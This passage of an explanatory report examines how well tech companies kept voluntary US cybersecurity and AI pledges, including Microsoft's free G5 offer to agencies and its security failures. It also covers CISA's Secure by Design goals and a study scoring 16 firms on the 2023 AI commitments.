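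IBM called its 119,500 cybersecurity trainees "learners" without defining the term. For its 30 million goal, it counts learners who have "engaged with free IBM training content", 11.5 million by the end of 2023, and a person could meet that test without finishing anything. If IBM counted its cybersecurity trainees in the same way, the 119,500 would be closer to enrolments than to completed courses. Some press accounts made the cybersecurity promise sound stricter than it was. Matishak's *What did the White House and U.S. tech giants pledge to do* described it as training people "for careers in cybersecurity", which the White House text did not.

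IBM has shown elsewhere that it can report regularly on such a promise. Under a separate European pledge to train 25,000 EU citizens, it agreed to review and update the status every six months. By the end of 2024 it had trained 7,960 of them, under a third of the target, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. In the week of the summit, Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Axios that he supported new rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems because "once it's transparent, everyone will improve". The American training pledge had no reporting schedule, and the last public figure for it is 119,500.

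Microsoft's training pledge was vaguer than IBM's at first, but the company later made it more exact. At the summit, Microsoft said only that it would expand its partnerships with community colleges and non-profit groups, which one new partner would satisfy. By the time of its *Annual Report 2022* (2022), it had committed to train and recruit 250,000 people into the US cybersecurity workforce by 2025. That pledge is much harder to meet because it requires people to take jobs as well as courses.

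### Amazon, Apple and the smaller pledges

Amazon made the two most concrete pledges at the summit. The first was to give the public free access to the security awareness course it gives its own employees. Matishak reported that this would start in October 2021, and Amazon put the course online that month.

The second was a free device for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. The White House said the device would be available to all account holders at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, while GeekWire reported that it was for "qualifying" customers. The offer that followed was limited to US customers who had spent more than $100 a month on AWS for three months in a row.

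Amazon kept its pledge as the company had worded it but delivered part of the White House version, which made the offer sound wider than it was. Gonsalves thought Amazon's and Apple's promises on multi-factor authentication did little to "move the needle".

Apple promised a programme to improve security throughout its technology supply chain. It would work with its suppliers, more than 9,000 of them in the United States, to drive "mass adoption" of multi-factor authentication, security training, fixes for known flaws, event logging and plans for responding to attacks. These are sensible practices, and progress on each could have been measured, for example by the share of suppliers that require a second proof of identity for remote access. Apple gave neither a starting figure nor a target, and set no date. The pledge therefore gives no basis for judging whether adoption by, say, 500 of the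 9,000 suppliers would count as success.

Microsoft, Google, IBM and the insurers Travelers and Coalition also agreed to take part in a federal project to draw up a framework for securing the technology supply chain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, led the project. The companies did not specify what taking part would involve.

Insurers could act faster than most other summit participants because they write the terms of their own policies. Resilience said it would require customers to meet a minimum standard of security before it covered them. The pledge is unusual in including a penalty, though the penalty falls on the customer. Resilience might well have done this without the summit, since an insurer pays fewer claims when its customers are harder to hack. Coalition said it would let any organisation use its risk assessment and monitoring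 platform for free, which can also bring an insurer new customers.

The education bodies made some of the largest claims. Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computing in schools, pledged to teach cybersecurity concepts to over 3 million students in three years. GeekWire divides this into 2 million schoolchildren to be taught and another million whom the group hoped to reach with a video series called "How Not to Get Hacked". Judging the pledge would require separate counts, because watching a video is a limited form of teaching. The University of Texas System spoke of retraining over 1 million workers "by making available" entry-level courses, with no deadline. It could make a course available to a million people without a million people taking it. Girls Who Code promised a programme of short credentials for groups that the technology industry has tended to exclude, but gave no number.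 Whatcom Community College, in Washington State, mostly announced that it had already been designated a national cybersecurity centre.

A lack of news is poor evidence that a company kept its pledge, because there would also be no news if the company had quietly dropped it. Axios suggested at the time that silence might be good news, and it may be a sign of successful cyber defences, which stop attacks that would have made headlines.

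### Secure by Design, 2024

In May 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, tried a different kind of pledge. Officials had told the 2021 guests that they wanted software to be secure when it leaves the factory. CISA now turned that wish into seven goals for companies that sell software to organisations, and gave each signatory one year to show progress. In plain words, the company would:

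1. get more of its customers to use multi-factor authentication;
2. reduce default passwords, the factory-set ones that are the same on every copy of a product;
3. cut back at least one whole class of flaw across its products, instead of fixing flaws one at a time;
4. get more customers to install security updates;
5. publish a policy that allows outsiders to look for flaws in its products and report them, and promise not to sue those who do so in good faith;
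6. publish prompt and accurate records of serious flaws, including their root cause;
7. make it easier for customers to gather evidence of a break-in.

Sixty-eight companies signed at the launch, among them AWS, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the number passed 250 by early 2025.

The main improvement in the 2024 goals is that they concern products and customers. Microsoft could have kept its 2021 pledge by spending $20 billion on security while still selling software with weak default settings. The 2024 goals make the company answerable for those settings. The shorter term also makes the pledge easier to check. Companies that signed in May 2024 owed an account by May 2025, whereas checking the 2021 spending pledges in 2026 means reconstructing five years of spending.

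Outsiders can check some of the seven goals without the company's help. They can see whether a company's website has a policy on reporting security flaws, and whether that policy rules out legal action against people who report them. They can count how many of the company's entries in the public catalogue of flaws lack a root cause, and they can buy a product to see whether it comes with a default password. But only the company knows what share of its customers use multi-factor authentication or install updates on time, so for those goals the public depends on what the company chooses to publish.

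The goals are also weaker than they look, because most required a company only to demonstrate "measurable" progress and let it pick the measure. A firm that raised its customers' use of multi-factor authentication from 40% to 41% in a year would have made measurable progress, while one that stayed at 95% would not, though its customers would be far safer. CISA set no common threshold, perhaps because a single number would have been too easy for some companies and out of reach for others. Companies that could not show progress could explain to the agency what they had tried, which was more lenient than recording a missed target but more useful to the government than silence.

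In an overview published as part of its commitment, Google wrote that it had followed secure-by-design principles for over two decades. This is another form of the baseline problem, because a company with a long record can fill a progress report with things it was already doing. AWS is a clearer case. In May 2024, the month it signed the pledge, it began to require multi-factor authentication for the most powerful logins on its customers' main accounts. This went well beyond its 2021 promise to send out free devices, because customers could no longer decline. But AWS had announced the requirement in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed. The requirement therefore counts fully towards keeping the pledge, though it is very weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

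A single verdict on the Secure by Design pledge would mean little, because the first 68 signatories and seven goals make 476 results to assess, and each company described its own progress. CISA was the obvious body to collect and compare these accounts. In April 2025, weeks before the first companies' year was up, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two senior advisers who had led much of the work on the programme, left the agency amid wide cuts to the federal workforce. The companies' promises still stood, but the pressure to report on them had depended on CISA's staff.

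## Microsoft's free security upgrades and its security record after 2021

At the 2021 summit Microsoft also promised the government $150 million in technical services to help it upgrade its digital security. This was much smaller than the company's $20 billion spending pledge, but the effects of the smaller pledge are much better documented. In 2024 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an account that drew on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer. Microsoft delivered the help, and within about two years much of the federal government was also paying the company for a more expensive licence.

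### How the offer came about

Microsoft sells its office software to federal agencies in tiers. In 2021 many federal employees had the G3 licence, which left out the advanced security tools included in the G5, the most expensive tier. The SolarWinds attackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and employees on the G3 lacked features that might have alerted them to the intrusion. At a congressional hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was a profit centre. Smith replied that, apart from the company's philanthropy, "everything that we do is designed to generate a return".

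Microsoft first made a smaller offer, a free one-year trial of a tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Fewer agencies accepted it than the company had hoped. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, called this a "lesson learned".

Anne Neuberger then phoned Smith and asked for an initiative that the White House could announce at the summit. The administration thought that agencies' existing licences should include the advanced tools, and that products should arrive with the safest settings switched on. An executive told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider giving the tools away permanently. Smith's team instead offered agencies the G5 security tools free for up to a year, with Microsoft's consultants installing them. Employees called this the White House Offer.

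ProPublica reported in a 2025 follow-up that the consultants and the software needed different legal arrangements. Federal law has long restricted unpaid services to the government, because a supposed volunteer might later demand payment that Congress never approved. Since 1947, donors have been exempt if they waive payment in writing and in advance. Microsoft used this exemption for the consultants' work, which it valued at $150 million. It gave away the software as a "100% discount" on agencies' existing contracts.

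The figure in the public pledge therefore covered only the consultants. Most people would have taken it for a donation of expert help, and the consultants' work was one. The cost to taxpayers came from the licences, once the discount ended.

### What a free year was worth

The G5's retail price was nearly 60% above the G3's. If the G3 costs 100 per user per year, the G5 costs almost 160. During the free year, an agency kept paying 100 while using the G5, so Microsoft gave up about 60 per user. In each paid year after that, Microsoft received about 60 more per user than before.

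| Year | Agency that stays on the G3 pays | Agency that takes the offer and renews pays | Microsoft's running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free year | 100 | 100 | −60 |
| First paid year | 100 | 160 | 0 |
| Second paid year | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Third paid year | 100 | 160 | +120 |

Microsoft recovers the whole discount with a single paid renewal, and the table probably overstates what the company risked. Federal officials had balked at the price of the G5 for years, so in many cases Microsoft would not have made the sale anyway. Its real outlay was the consultants' time and the cost of running the extra tools. Excluding the consultants, Microsoft would have broken even if only one customer in three had renewed and stayed for three paid years.

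The index leaves out the discounts that large customers often get on the retail price. It also leaves out spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which charges by use. Other Microsoft products that customers were likely to buy next ran on Azure, and salespeople expected the upgrades to "spin the meter". Nor does the index count what an agency could save by dropping security products that the G5 replaced. If it had been spending more than 60 a user on those, the upgrade lowered its bill. How much agencies saved this way does not appear to be public.

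Agencies could refuse to renew, but leaving was expensive. Suppose, on the same index, that a rival sells equally good protection for 40 per user a year, against 60 for Microsoft's upgrade, and that installing either product and training staff costs 100 per user. An agency starting from nothing should buy the rival's. But once Microsoft's consultants have installed the G5 for free, switching to the rival would cost 100 per user, which would take five years to recover at a saving of 20 a year. The agency may reasonably stay with the more expensive product. The free consultants did as much to create this lock-in as the free software did.

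### The renewals and the displaced competitors

According to the former salespeople, Microsoft planned for this. The consultants were to get desks, phones and network access inside the agencies, so that the new tools would become part of employees' daily work. A vice president, Wes Anderson, asked the teams that dealt with the Defense Department to forecast which customers would pay for the G5 when the offer ended. Microsoft said that forecasting is routine in nearly every industry, and that it had borne a significant cost "with no guarantee of renewal".

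The former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same, according to Karan Sondhi, one of the few former employees who spoke under their own name. Salespeople advised agencies to remove competitors' security products as redundant, which was known inside the company as the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi said that one upgrade could displace half a dozen or more suppliers. Executives at the security companies Trellix and Proofpoint told ProPublica that their companies had lost federal business.

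Sondhi now works for Trellix, and most of the other former employees were anonymous, so their accounts of the company's motives call for some caution. The main facts are better established, because Microsoft confirmed the free year, the discount and the written agreements. It disputed their account of its motives, and Faehl said customers had kept the upgrades because they performed well.

In 2024 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Defense Department's IT, cited switching costs to justify placing a $5.2 billion order directly with Microsoft, without competition. It wrote that changing supplier "would result in additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts", as ProPublica reported in its 2025 follow-up.

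### The legal objections and the replies

Federal agencies normally have to buy through open competition. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argued that the free services let agencies bypass that process and tied them to Microsoft for later purchases. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the White House Offer might also fall under procurement rules that forbid government employees to accept anything of value from a company that wants government business. He compared the offer to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars.

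Nagle's argument is weaker than Tillipman's. The rule usually concerns personal perks such as meals and tickets, and he knew of no earlier case that had applied it his way. Microsoft said that such discounts are common and that contract teams on both sides had reviewed the deals. Tillipman's objection does not depend on a broken rule, and she proposed that the government consider restricting free IT services.

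Christopher Sagers, a law professor at Cleveland State University, raised an antitrust objection. He said Microsoft might have engaged in "exclusionary conduct" by making its product hard to leave before any competition took place. Conduct is exclusionary when a dominant company shuts out rivals instead of competing on merit. Microsoft replied that it had designed the offer specifically to avoid such problems.

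Microsoft later withdrew its account of how it had checked the deal for antitrust problems. Faehl first said that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns at the company's request. Tim Wu, then Biden's adviser on competition policy, remembered a short, informal call in which Smith said he wanted to calm Microsoft's "overly paranoid" lawyers. Wu said he had made clear that nobody in the White House could approve the deal, which is a matter for the Justice Department or the FTC. After ProPublica asked about the review, a Microsoft spokesperson said that Faehl had been misinformed and that the company had never sought formal approval. Wu also said that Smith had described the offer only as better security for agencies and had not mentioned its commercial side.

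John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer at the time, told ProPublica that any company would try to increase its business, and that the department chose Microsoft's tools because "we knew it worked". A spokesperson said the department had tested several suppliers' products, but declined to name them. The White House, which had promoted the offer in 2021, later said that Microsoft alone was responsible for it and that each agency had made its own decision.

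The FTC has since looked into how Microsoft combines its office software with security and cloud services, ProPublica reported. By early 2026 the agency had sent legal demands for information to at least half a dozen companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*. Kim (2026), in *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*, described an investigation into whether Microsoft's licensing terms lock customers in.

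In October 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed bringing Microsoft's business software under its new powers over digital markets. *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the regulator's concern that customers find it too difficult to switch. According to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns*, Microsoft says its products work alongside competitors' services, and a final decision is due by February 2027.

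Microsoft kept the pledge as worded, though the $150 million is its own valuation of its consultants' time. Lock-in was a side effect that Microsoft did not announce. It is harder to say how many agencies would have bought the G5 anyway. The SolarWinds attack had frightened them, and Faehl called it "a wakeup call". But sales had been slow for years, and the salespeople described the offer as a rare opportunity.

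### The theft of officials' email in 2023

The best evidence that the G5 tools were useful comes from an attack on Microsoft's cloud. In June 2023 the State Department noticed odd activity in its email system. The department had bought G5, which gave it a log of every time someone opened a mailbox item, and its staff had written an alert based on this log. Customers without the premium service could not see the log. The State Department told Microsoft, which had not noticed the problem.

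The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a body of officials and outside experts, in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that hackers linked to China had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

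The hackers got in with a stolen key. When someone logs in to an online service, it issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail system lets in anyone whose pass carries a valid signature. Whoever has the key can make passes for any account it covers. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that the mail systems of companies and governments accepted passes signed with it too. Microsoft had no alarm for old keys or for passes it had not issued.

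The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It supported this partly by comparing Microsoft with competitors such as Google, which replaced keys automatically wherever it could and had rebuilt its login systems after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009. Each practice the Board recommended was already in use by at least one major cloud provider.

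The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company explained in a blog post how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for this explanation, and admitted this to the Board in November. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it, and it still did not know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk.

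None of this breaks the 2021 pledge to invest $20 billion, which covered spending and not results. Some of the causes were also older than the pledge. Microsoft believes, though without specific evidence, that the theft began with a break-in to its corporate network between April and August 2021, while it was preparing its offer for the summit. Still, the Board found in 2024 that Microsoft had put too little weight on security investment, which is awkward for a company well into a five-year programme of security spending. The Board was not auditing the pledge and gave no spending figures, so its finding does not show whether Microsoft had fallen behind on it.

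The Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs, a practice Microsoft had followed "until recently". The logs were among the features that the White House had wanted included in agencies' existing licences in 2021, but agencies without the G5 got them only after the theft.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, before the Board had finished its review. After the Board's report, Microsoft pledged to put security "above all else". That pledge is too vague to test, but the programme also has objectives that Microsoft reports on.

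According to Microsoft's latest report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made "significant progress". "Significant" is as open to interpretation as "measurable" was in the Secure by Design pledge of 2024. The figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) are more useful. The company reports that logins resistant to phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) now protect 99.97% of its combinations of users and devices. It has also shut down 1.4 million unused apps and blocked public access to more than 732,000 resources.

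These steps address the kinds of weaknesses that attackers have used, so they probably make Microsoft safer. But the figures are the company's own, and high percentages can mislead when an intruder needs only one way in, as in 2023, when the hackers needed one key. If Microsoft had a million combinations of users and devices, protecting 99.97% of them would leave 300 unprotected.

Microsoft aims to move its critical products and services by 2029 to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Outsiders can hold the company to that date, though Microsoft decides which products count as critical. Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board that had harshly criticised Microsoft, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to clear out old technology and improve its basic security.

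### SharePoint and the engineers in China

In July 2025, some 20 months into the programme, Microsoft announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had exploited flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation. ProPublica reported that the attacks, on the version that customers run on their own servers, reached hundreds of companies and government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration. Microsoft had released a fix on 8 July, but hackers got round it. The company released an emergency update on 20 July and acknowledged that the earlier one had only partly dealt with the flaws (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day*, 2025).

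The known damage to the federal government seems to have been small. Homeland Security had no evidence that the hackers had taken its data, and the Energy Department, which includes the nuclear agency, said it was "minimally impacted". ProPublica also found that a team in China maintained this version of SharePoint, though it is unknown whether the team had anything to do with the attacks. Microsoft said that a US-based engineer supervised the team and that the company was already moving the work elsewhere.

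The same month, ProPublica had revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its most sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Hiring only such people would have cost more, so about a decade earlier Microsoft had created a workaround in which foreign engineers wrote the commands and Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered them into the government's system. One contractor advertised the escort job at a starting rate of $18 an hour, with technical skills preferred but not required. An escort told ProPublica that "we really can't tell" whether the commands were malicious.

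Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it had described the arrangement in its documents for the government. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system saw no extra threat from staff in other countries. ProPublica later found that the security plans Microsoft gave the Defense Department left out key details. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether the China-based engineers had compromised national security (ProPublica). By then Microsoft had stopped using those engineers on the department's systems. In September the Pentagon banned all its IT suppliers from using staff in China for such work, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel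 following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

Sherman had defended the choice of the G5, but he criticized Microsoft over the escorts. He had not known about them, and wrote that Microsoft "needs to admit this was wrong" (ProPublica).

It is tempting to list these failures as broken promises, but few of them match anything that Microsoft had voluntarily pledged.

| Failure | Closest voluntary pledge | Did it break the pledge? |
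|---|---|---|
| Theft of officials' email, 2023 | $20 billion for security (2021) | No, since the pledge concerned spending |
| Wrong explanation left uncorrected, 2023–24 | None | No pledge covered it |
| SharePoint attacks, 2025 | Secure by Design, and security "above all else" (both 2024) | Cannot be told, since neither promised products without flaws |
| China-based engineers on defence systems, until 2025 | None | No pledge covered it, but a Defense Department rule did |

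The escort system shows that binding rules need checking as much as pledges do. The citizenship rule was binding, and Hegseth said Microsoft had designed the system to comply with contracting rules. The system still lasted nearly ten years because the officials who might have objected did not know about it.

The security failures are therefore weak evidence about whether Microsoft keeps its word, but better evidence about the risk that came with the White House Offer. The offer gave agencies stronger tools but also made them more dependent on a company whose own systems had serious weaknesses.

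### Near-free AI for government agencies

In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced cheap AI deals under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each agency for $1 a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. These were contracts rather than voluntary pledges, but they fit the familiar pattern of a nearly free start followed by a real price. In a 2026 article on what AI buyers could learn from the government's move to cloud computing, ProPublica compared them with the White House Offer and advised agencies to "be wary of freebies". It pointed to the GSA's own warning that the cost of using AI can grow quickly unless agencies set limits and review their consumption.

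The introductory prices have begun to expire. Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official, said in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*). In May she had said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools. From October, OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with usage-based charges, discounted by 50% until the end of 2028 (MeriTalk, *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*). Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount on usage-based charges as its own $1 offer neared its end (ExecutiveGov, *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement*, 2026). Google extended its 47-cent price to 28 February 2027 (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

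ProPublica's comparison is only partly right for these three companies. Agencies could try several products at almost no cost and compare them, while the White House Offer came from a single supplier. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum order, so an agency that stops using a model stops paying for it. Laura Stanton of the GSA said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase, which is a good reason for a trial. An agency could still become locked in if it builds its software and procedures around one company's model, since it would have to rebuild and retest them to switch.

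Microsoft's AI deal looks much more like its 2021 offer. In September 2025 it agreed to provide Copilot, its AI assistant, free for up to 12 months, with discounts in later years. Only customers with the G5 licence could get the free period, according to GSA (2025). There were millions of them, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025). Agencies that had moved to the G5 through the White House Offer therefore qualified for the next free trial, unlike those that had stayed on the G3. Agencies could sign up until September 2026, so the last free periods may run until September 2027.

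## How 16 companies scored on the 2023 AI commitments

Each company at the 2021 summit wrote its own pledge, which makes their records hard to compare. The 16 signatories of the 2023 AI commitments all made the same eight promises, so researchers can judge them by the same criteria. In 2025, Wang and colleagues, a team from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored the companies on 30 indicators. On average, the companies met a little over half. OpenAI met the most, 25, and Apple the fewest, 4.

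The average depends heavily on the study's rule of giving a company credit only for what the company itself had published. A low score can therefore mean that a company did little or that it published little, and for most of the eight promises an outsider cannot tell which.

### From eight promises to 30 questions

Wang and colleagues took the indicators from the wording of the commitments. They drew two from the promise to reward people who report flaws and seven from the promise to publish reports on AI systems.

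The seventh promise, on research into risks to society, was among the hardest to turn into indicators. In its detailed wording, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products, and to advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing the risks of AI. The study used four indicators for this promise, one each for the teams, safety research, privacy and children, but none for managing risks in general.

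"Empowering" a team has no agreed meaning, so the researchers had to define it. To pass, a company had to name its trust and safety team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Google and Inflection passed because their documents described trust and safety checks before a model's launch and teams with the authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe had an AI ethics engineering team and had described some of its work, but it failed because nothing showed how much power the team had. OpenAI also failed. More companies would probably have passed a looser test, such as whether a team existed.

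The researchers gathered each company's blog posts, technical reports, product policies and similar documents. For every company and indicator, they also put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it found. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. The cut-off date was 31 December 2024.

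Scores on indicators that concern a particular model are based on the company's flagship. This avoided having to decide which models the commitments cover, but some of the zeros may be for models that the July 2023 wording did not cover.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator as yes or no. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and all four researchers discussed the rest until they reached a decision. The study calls this agreement substantial, but some of it would be expected by chance. About 53% of the final scores are yes, and two scorers answering yes at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The actual agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

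The other 117 decisions, almost a quarter of the total, were therefore open to argument. Each of the top four companies is one indicator, or 3.3 percentage points, ahead of the next, so their exact order means little.

### The ranking

The totals in the table come from the study's results for each indicator. The last column shows whether each company belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

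| Company | Signed | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% | Yes |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | Yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | Yes |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% | No |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | No |
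| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | No |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 46.7% | No |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% | No |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40.0% | No |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | No |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | No |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% | No |

The forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned them some points, because the study counted the forum as a place where companies share information with each other about risks. Without the two indicators for this, the averages are still 72.6% and 42.1%. The forum also publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the members are large developers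 at or near the frontier, which were the main target of the commitments and already published a lot about their models.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. However, six of the seven early signatories are forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored below the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but signing early doesn't seem to have made a difference beyond what forum membership explains.

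Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. It got credit for describing what its models can do, safety research, privacy work and belonging to a consortium the government set up. Its score is weak evidence of what it would have achieved in the time the others had.

### Checking the averages

The average score differs between versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues. It is 52% in the abstract for the NeurIPS conference and 53% in the fullest version. In the shorter version for an AI ethics conference, it is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the text.

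The paper gives inconsistent scores for Palantir and Scale AI. Its text lists both at 36.7%, or 11 points, but its detailed results table gives Palantir 14 points and Scale AI 12. Across all 16 companies, the scores in the text add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%, while those in the table add up to 256, or 53.3%. The averages for forum members and early signatories also match the table, so the table is probably the final version and the two scores in the text are out of date.

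The table gives Scale AI credit for sharing information with other companies, but the appendix, which gives a reason for every score, does not, because the company's partnerships were commercial. Using the appendix's score would make the average 53.1%. None of these totals rounds to 54%, but the differences are too small to matter.

The error on the promise about model weights is larger. The abstract gives an average score of 17%, but the text gives 22.9%. The promise has three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, Amazon and Google met one each, and the text gives the other eleven companies, including Palantir, zero. That is 8 points out of 48, or 16.7%, which rounds to the abstract's figure.

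The higher figure includes three points for Palantir. According to the appendix, the researchers gave it full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier developer. Those points raise the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, but in the text the researchers still count Palantir among the companies that scored zero and say that no company got full marks. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%. Palantir's three points don't reflect any security practice, so 17% is the better figure.

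The ranking also depends on how the indicators are weighted. The study counts every indicator equally, so public reports, with seven indicators, count more than three times as much as rewards for finding flaws, with two. If each of the eight promises counts equally, the overall average falls to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic stay at the top.

### Results by promise

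| Promise | Indicators | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering all the listed risks |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | All 16 companies passed one indicator by joining a consortium |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | 23% with Palantir's default points |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
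| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | Half the companies passed by default |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | High on capabilities, low on safety tests |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only two companies passed on empowering their teams |
| Helping with society's challenges | 3 | 35% | No company passed on helping citizens understand AI |

The 92% average for marking AI content is the most misleading result in the study. The study gave full scores to eight companies that had nothing to mark because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, still the highest average for any promise. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that sets a standard for labelling where a picture or recording came from. Apple, which was not affiliated with the coalition,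 scored zero.

These default points also raise the overall average, which is just under 50% without them and without Palantir's default points for model weights. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from promises that the researchers thought did not apply to it.

The 64% for public reports combines two groups of indicators with very different results. The pass rate was 86% on the four that cover a model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and prohibited uses. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, and all but Apple listed uses that they did not allow. The pass rate was 35% on the other three, which cover information that can embarrass a company: safety evaluations, the model's effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave). Only five companies reported safety evaluations, and only five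 reported adversarial testing results.

There was a similar gap between joining a group and sharing information. Every company belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency had set up. The study did not count membership as evidence that companies told each other about risks there, and only seven got credit for belonging to a forum that shared such information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements with the government, got credit for sharing information with it.

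Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, usually through payments called bug bounties. This should have been among the easiest promises to keep, since companies need people to know about a bounty and so have every reason to advertise it. Wang and colleagues link the low scores to earlier research which found that company policies can discourage outside testing, partly because testers fear legal action.

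Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. Salesforce got no credit for 19 internal red-teaming exercises because it had not shown that they covered the listed dangers. Stability AI and Scale AI each passed on outside red-teaming by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Amazon failed on the range of risks it tested for, partly because the researchers found no evidence of tests for self-replication (a model making copies of itself). Anthropic passed, but the reason given for its score does not mention self-replication either.

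The researchers were also strict about some vague promises and lenient about others. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no credit for it toward the promise to help citizens understand AI, because the fund focused on what AI can do and left out its nature, limits and impact. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this contradiction. They gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that pointed the other way, and they question whether promises this broad mean much.

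The researchers published every score with its reason and source, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the results.

### What the scores can and cannot show

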